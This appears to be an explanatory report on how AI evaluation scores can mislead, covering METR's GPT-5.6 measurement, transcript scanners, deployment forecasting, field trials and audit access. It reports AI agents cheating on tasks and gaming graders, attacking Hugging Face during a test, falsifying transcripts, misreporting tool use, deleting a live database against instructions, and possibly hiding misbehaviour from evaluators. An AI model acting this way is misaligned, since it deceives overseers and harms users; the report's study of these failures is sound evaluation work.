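METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but nobody observed it try and fail. That figure also depends on how much cheating METR detected, since missed cases still count as successes. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. Discarding them could also bias the estimate if the model cheats mainly when a task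 is too hard for it. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding loopholes and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The choice also affects comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be an enormous jump. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so an auditor who relies on the conclusion is relying partly on the developer's own figures.

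METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often the model cheats. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

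### What transcripts reveal

An agent gets the same pass mark whether it solved the problem or found the answer in a file. Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators need to analyse the logs, which record an agent's instructions, actions, results and grading. Evaluators can also use logs to find out why a score is too low. In some benchmarks, tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks.

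Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They ran 13 models on 50 tasks and started with the tasks that almost no model could solve. LLM judges then read the logs and the official answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They concluded that 25 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

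Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely because the researchers looked for faults first in tasks that models had failed, and removing the hardest tasks raises the average. The correction is therefore justified only if the faults were real. The researchers later learned that another team had found many of the same faults.

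The logs also showed a difference between two models with about the same overall score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the lender would want to know if its assistant waives fees whenever a customer insists.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, and that a success that relies on a leaked answer may disappear in a different environment. This is their reply to the objection that only outcomes matter, so a shortcut that works is a sign of ability. They also ask evaluators to check whether the suspicious behaviour occurs in runs that passed, because if almost all the cheating is in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score.

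A transcript can't reveal a fault in scoring software that runs out of the agent's sight, and the transcript itself may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. Evaluators therefore need at least some records that the agent can't alter.

### Checking automated scanners against people

A single task can produce 100 million tokens or more, too much for anyone to read. Evaluators therefore use scanners, which search transcripts for chosen patterns. Some look for fixed phrases, and others use an LLM judge with a rubric.

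*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to the method that the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI worked on with METR and other organisations. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it against human labels and use the results. In the guide's main example, a model did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. In some transcripts it declined to do parts of the work, but a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so the team built an LLM scanner.

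They tested the scanner on 400 samples using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

The scanner's F1 score for detecting refusals, which combines sensitivity to true cases with precision (the share of flags that are right), was 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and a single researcher had labelled the samples. The guide lists evaluation awareness among the abstract behaviours for which the best method is still an open question.

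Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, gave scanners a harder job. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw, ran them with two models and compared the results with 742 human reviews. The precision figures below are approximate, calculated from the sensitivities and F1 scores in the paper:

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision |
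|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available without doing the task | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 61% | 44% | 70% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 17% | 12% |

The first row is the most relevant to cheating. GPT-5.4 missed about three in ten cases, and most of its flags were wrong. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the reviewers could see the scanner's output before giving their own marks. Many of the estimates are imprecise because true cases were rare.

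The scanners still found real problems. In one task from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels in the final plot. It read the labels in the plotting code instead of running the programs. But the scanners also flagged nearly all the transcripts from a hacking benchmark, probably because looking for hidden information is part of that task. In one of these, the agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from training, and neither the scanners nor the human reviewer could determine whether this was cheating or fair use of public knowledge.

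Kirgis and colleagues argue that checking a transcript for one behaviour is much easier than doing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still scan transcripts well. Mohl and colleagues' results support this for some flaws but not others, so an evaluator needs human labels for each kind of flaw and each benchmark.

Sensitivity also determines how many transcripts an evaluator has to check before "we found no cheating" means much. If cheating occurs in a share r of runs and the reader or scanner has sensitivity S, the chance of finding none in n independent runs is

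(1 − rS)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues want to rule out a cheating rate of 5% or more. At a sensitivity of 80%, which they assume for people, an evaluator has to read about 75 transcripts to reduce the chance of finding no cheating to 5% when one run in 20 involves it. The number rises to about 120 at 50% sensitivity and about 240 at 25%. An evaluator who reads only 20 transcripts at 80% sensitivity has a 44% chance of missing the cheating entirely.

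### Closed environments and realistic tasks

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by removing answer files and later versions of the code from the test environment, and by blocking the internet. But this also takes away tools the model may have in real use, and it can't remove answers the model remembers from training. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

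An evaluator that finds a leak can close it and rerun the affected tasks, which avoids METR's choice between three unsatisfactory ways of counting. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved detector found 11 cases in which a group of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the agents solved 8 of them properly. The score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly found cases as wrong without rerunning them.

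More realistic tasks address the problem of models recognising tests, not the problem of cheating. Some giveaways are easy to remove once someone notices them. Dubois and colleagues describe one in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, where error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Others are harder to remove. One technique deletes the last reply from a real conversation and has the tested model write a new one, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

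A test is realistic enough if the model finds its transcripts no more suspicious than real ones from the same kind of work. The model doesn't need to be certain that it is in real use, since models are often unsure about real conversations too. The lender could check this by removing personal details from real customer enquiries, mixing them with its test conversations, and asking the model which are which. If the model fails to tell them apart, recognition is a less likely explanation for a good score, although the model may be hiding what it knows.

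## How well test scores predict behaviour in deployment

A model may handle a test exactly as it handles real work and still do worse once people start using it. The hypothetical lender's assistant gave the right figure on 94% of test items, but each item was a single clear question, and nearly all were about standard mortgages. Whether customers will get the right figure as often, which is a question of external validity, depends on how their conversations differ from the test.

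### What changes after the test

Staff who write test questions know which details matter, but customers may forget to say that their loan is interest-only. Customers may also misread or ignore a correct answer.

Real conversations are also longer than test conversations. If the assistant has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each reply, and the mistakes are independent, about 18% of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later reply, or the customer may notice it and correct the assistant. Auditors therefore can't calculate the error rate for whole conversations from the rate for single replies alone.

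A model's error rate can change when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same. Say a model gets 2% of standard questions and 20% of unusual ones wrong. If 5% of the test questions are unusual, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If a new product raises that share to 40%, the overall error rate becomes 9.2%.

Tools add to the differences between tests and deployment, because real databases time out and change their formats, and a wrong action can do damage that a wrong answer can't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. When several AI systems work together, one system's mistake can become another's input. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if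 an AI model is safe*) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

### How few failures a test can exclude

Even a test that perfectly matches real use may be too small to reveal rare failures. As with undetected cheating, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the share of uses that end in failure. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures:

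r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the lender sees no failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 6,000 failures in a million uses. That rate may be tolerable if the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, but not if it reveals account details. The lender should decide what rate it could accept for each kind of failure before it chooses the size of the test.

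The limit is higher if the grader misses failures. The lender's judge catches only 70% of bad answers, so after 500 trials without a flag, the failure rate could still be about 0.85%. The limit also rises if the trials repeat questions. Asking 100 questions five times each counts as only 100 trials if each question always gets the same answer, which gives a limit of 3%.

Evaluators can find rare failures faster by choosing prompts that are likely to cause them. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

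### People using chatbots for medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford measured how much a model's results can change when people use it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses per group and compared them with doctors' answers.

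When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

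In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often.

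Neither of two common automated tests predicted these results. On 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about a scenario's topic when their human users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than the human participants did.

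Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now at least two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The scenarios were also imaginary. The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions, because one match was enough for a correct mark. That rule favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

### Code that passes its tests

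Automatic grading can also be more lenient than the people who have to work with the result. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

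Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than under the automatic grader, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

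The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because they had one attempt, while human developers normally get comments and try again. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models lack the ability. The models were released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 and range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also found weak evidence that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

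### Novices in a biology laboratory

The third comparison concerns dangerous knowledge, where a high score is a reason for worry. Models had already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus.

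In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. These numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

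Other results suggest that the models helped modestly. More people in the group with model access succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory. Their trial supports this for mid-2025 models and untrained users, but it sets no upper limit on how much current models could help or how much people who are better at prompting could benefit. It also can't show how inaccurate any particular benchmark was, because the benchmark questions and the laboratory tasks were different.

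### Whether agents behave the same way twice

Average scores also leave out whether someone who makes the same request tomorrow will get the same result. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton propose 12 measures of an agent's reliability, in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps in a similar order and use similar amounts of time and money |
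| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data format and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks its rules and how serious the violations are |

For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each of T tasks several times, calculates the success rate p on each, and averages:

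C = (1/T) × Σ(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on eight of ten tasks and always fails on the other two has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds on every task 80% of the time has a consistency of 0.36. Both are 80% accurate, but the lender could avoid the first agent's failures by not assigning it those two tasks, while the second agent could fail on any task.

Very high accuracy guarantees one kind of reliability, outcome consistency, because an agent with accuracy *a* can't have a consistency below (2*a* − 1)². The minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0.36 to 1, so the evaluator has to measure it.

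The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times under identical conditions, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because including it in the average could obscure a rare but severe failure.

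Reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better. But outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

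The overall score may understate the progress somewhat. Most models were already near the maximum for handling faults and format changes, so those components of the score had little room to rise. The score also treats an agent that reaches the right answer by two different routes as less consistent, which matters to someone who has to audit the steps but not to a customer. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random would average 0.2 on outcome consistency instead of 0. The results come from two benchmarks with one harness each.

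The reliability the lender needs depends on who sees the output first. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful to an employee who checks its drafts, but if it issues refunds on its own, every failure reaches a customer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on their surroundings or keep memories. Roughly, recoverability is whether the system can recover from a fault, and governability is whether people can keep it under control.

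### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can make a test more representative by taking its prompts from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version of this method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automatic grader measures how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and this rate is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations.

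The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the software after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing tests, which were available for nine kinds of misbehaviour and use prompts that caused problems in the past. The second assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

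| How much the real rate changed | Simulation beat the difficult prompts | Simulation beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| By less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All kinds of misbehaviour | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The simulation was clearly better than the older tests at predicting large changes. When rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But overall, its predictions weren't significantly better than assuming that nothing would change. The first row of the table also makes the simulation look better than it is, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly on the ones that did.

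The prediction error was largest for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools respond, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

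Imitating tools more accurately may help make tests more realistic. In an experiment with coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tool responses. When that model had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4-based checker could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests.

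The forecast can match the outcome even if both differ from the true rate of misbehaviour, because the same grader produced both numbers. If it misses half the cases each time, the forecast will still look accurate. The method also covers only one reply at a time and can't account for new uses. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. Even at this scale, the sample can miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

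The main obstacle for outsiders is that only the developer has the real conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. For pairs of models, the public data correctly predicted which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that governments and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. WildChat can give them a rough estimate for chatbots, but the researchers validated it only on OpenAI's models and not on agents. The lender could do better by using past enquiries from its own customers, with their permission.

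### Field trials and open-world evaluations

A field trial measures the result that matters by letting some people use the system and comparing them with others who don't. Its results can contradict both test scores and expectations. In an early-2025 trial, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

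The cost of such trials varies greatly. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in all, while the biology trial needed a secure laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Detecting small improvements requires many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 90% in the share of customers who understand their loan, the lender would need nearly 700 customers in each group. Trials are also slow, and developers have often replaced the models by the time researchers publish. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the biology trial was running. Very rare harms usually won't occur in a trial of a few hundred people.

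In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one long, realistic task, often on live services, and closely examine what it does. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four times this was because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent had lost track of its login details.

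The logs contained details that a pass mark would have left out. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking for help. Apple's reviewers also approved the app with a sound switch that did nothing. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

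An evaluation like this can show that something is possible before benchmarks do, because people can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. It provides little evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that succeeds only one time in 20 could still succeed in a single attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, that others can't repeat them exactly and that human help can make an agent look more independent than it is. The evaluations also require experts to read very long logs, and the experts may miss things.

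### Monitoring after release

Only monitoring in deployment covers the real users, tools and questions together, and only monitoring covers enough conversations to include rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 fails, a million conversations will contain about ten failures, but staff who read 1,000 at random would have only a 1% chance of seeing one. An automatic grader could read all million, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the good conversations, staff would have to pick out the ten failures from about 1,000 false alarms.

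Monitoring also has to continue throughout deployment, because a rate measured in the first week may no longer hold in the third month. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly because the company changed its system prompt and other settings.

The biggest drawback is that real people experience the failures before anyone finds them. Reading their conversations also raises privacy problems, and some harm never appears in them. If a customer misses a payment deadline because the model gave a wrong date, the lender may learn about it from a complaint or not at all. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends incident reporting for this reason and cites aviation, where an anonymous reporting system has greatly improved safety.

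### What an imperfect score can still do

Test scores still have some use, because in some of METR's results higher scores went together with more useful work. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of solutions that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would accept both rose sharply. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, more solutions passed, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing solutions (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code was of much lower quality.

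A test can rank models correctly even if it overstates their performance, as long as it overstates each model's by a similar amount. Suppose scores fall by an average of 20 points in real use, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. If two models are 3 points apart on the test, the lower-scoring one has about a one-in-three chance of being better in use. If they are 24 points apart, the chance is less than one in 1,000. The lender can therefore use the test to reduce ten candidates to three, then try those three with customers.

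A failed test can also be more informative to a buyer than a passed one. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Because the sample is small, the true share of problems with wrongly rejected solutions could be as high as about 19%, and OpenAI found far more overly strict tests among problems that its model kept failing. In the Oxford study, the models' exam scores were higher than their users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons. An assistant that can't answer a clear question when given all the facts is unlikely to do better with a confused customer.

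For dangerous abilities, by contrast, a high score is more informative than a low one. A low score can't show that the model is harmless, because the evaluator may have used a poor prompt or the agent may have got stuck on a login page. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could cause harm, as the biology trial suggests, but it is a good reason to keep safeguards in place while researchers investigate. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, though it is hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

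## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

An auditor checking a score may have only the API that any customer can use, or may work in the developer's offices and read records that no outsider has seen. Deeper access lets the auditor check more kinds of claims, but the auditor also needs enough test data for precise measurements and enough computing power to analyse the data.

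### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor sees | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Replies to the auditor's prompts | How often does the assistant give a wrong fee? |
| Word probabilities | The probability the model gave each word of a reply | Did the model train on the test questions? |
| Internal activity | The numbers the network calculates on the way to a reply | Does the model distinguish tests from real use? |
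| Weights | The network itself, which the auditor can run and alter | Does the model behave differently when the auditor suppresses signs of a test? |
| Documents and logs | Training records, internal reports, transcripts of past use | What happened in an incident, and what did the developer know? |

An auditor with the weights can run the model and so obtain everything in the rows above. Access to documents and logs is separate from access to the model. An auditor may have every transcript of an incident but no way to prompt the model, or may have the weights but not know how the developer trained them.

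### Comparing the three resources

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much each resource improves an audit. They varied together how much of the model's calculation the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor can make, and the size of the probe, the neural network the auditor uses to analyse the results.

For each combination, they trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. The lowest level of access includes only the model's answer. The next adds its raw score or word probabilities, and further levels add internal layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

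Let P(ℓ, n, p) be the best result an auditor can get with access level ℓ, n queries and a probe of p parameters. A contour line of P joins the combinations that give the same result. Suppose 1,000 queries without access to internal activity give the same result as 100 queries with access to one internal layer. If the developer refuses internal access, the auditor could then ask for more queries instead. If no number of queries gives the same result, extra queries can't make up for the missing access.

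The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Their contour charts show the best of the 64 test scores, which an auditor couldn't count on getting. For example, when the probe had only the text to detect one model's lies, the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78.

### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimates how differently a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups:

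Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a classifier approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 50% of the other's, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and allowed the probe between 4 and 100 queries per classifier.

Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

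The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it more precisely with more queries. With 50 queries per group, the standard error of the gap in the loan example is about 0.10, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 per group, the standard error is about 0.01.

The benefit of computing power may apply less widely. An auditor needs very little of it to subtract one average from another, whereas the probe had to learn the calculation from examples. With 100 queries, the probe took in 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

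### Substituted responses

A dishonest developer could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. For example, if the model rejects a loan application that the auditor submits, the developer could send back the model's approval of a similar applicant.

To imitate this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers. For each query, they chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish substituted responses from honest ones, measuring its success by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

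When the probe saw only the classifier's answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power the probe had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Together, these gains raised the average to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable detection. However, that average includes tests with a single query per classifier, where the probe did little better than chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

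How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers picked substitutes without matching the confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

The experiment assumes that the developer hands over the real internal activity for the substituted input. A developer that could forge convincing activity for the original query would be harder to catch. An auditor with the weights could avoid the problem by running the query and comparing the answers.

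### Lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and about 5,000 labelled transcripts from each. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instructions.

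| What the probe sees | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the internal layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These are averages over the four models, using the largest probe. Most of the gain from internal access came from the first layer made available to the probe, the one nearest the output. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave a slightly better result than 3,000 without it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large improved the result by at most 0.035.

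How far more data could make up for less access depended on the model. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave about the same AUROC (0.86) as 100 transcripts with activity from one internal layer (0.85). For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts without internal activity gave a much lower AUROC (0.88) than 100 with one layer (0.98). An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore suit another badly.

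The study probably understates what an auditor can do with answers alone, because its text-only probe received only a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, without their order. A person or a capable language model could catch the Bishkek lie by knowing what Bishkek is. Internal activity should be more useful when nobody can check the reply against known facts.

The researchers also tested the probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lie. In the first, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. In the second, it gives a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives in a neutral setting. In the third, it describes itself as the opposite of what it usually says it is. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on these. On the changed multiple-choice answers, the probes for Llama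 and Mistral did no better than guessing.

More access and more data sometimes made the probes perform worse. On the multiple-choice lies, they did best with word probabilities and slightly worse when they also had internal activity. With full access, raising the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar lies from 0.70 to 0.67, although more data helped for some combinations of model and lie. This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, which helps little when a model lies for another reason. Auditors seldom have labelled examples of the lies that worry them most, so the 0.67 is a better guide to a real audit than the 0.99.

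### From the experiments to a real audit

An auditor couldn't draw these contour lines for the model under audit, because that requires every level of access, including those the developer refuses, and the true answers the audit is supposed to find. Goyal and colleagues intend the method for controlled research, and the general patterns found there could help regulators and companies decide what an auditor should get.

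It is too early to say how general the patterns are, because two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and the third used short, mostly prompted lies by open models. The study measures computing power only by the size of the probe. It leaves out the computation needed to run a large model thousands of times or read millions of words of logs, which can be greater in practice.

### The argument over deeper access

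Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, which Goyal and colleagues cite, that seeing only a model's answers is not enough for a rigorous audit. The substitution experiment supports this, since answers alone were useless there. The fairness experiment suggests that some audits need little more than answers if the auditor can ask enough questions.

There is some evidence that deeper access helps auditors find a model's hidden objectives. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and other researchers have found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals perform only slightly better than those that use just its answers.

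Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal information. Access also creates security risks. Researchers have used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data, train imitations and get around safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's controls.

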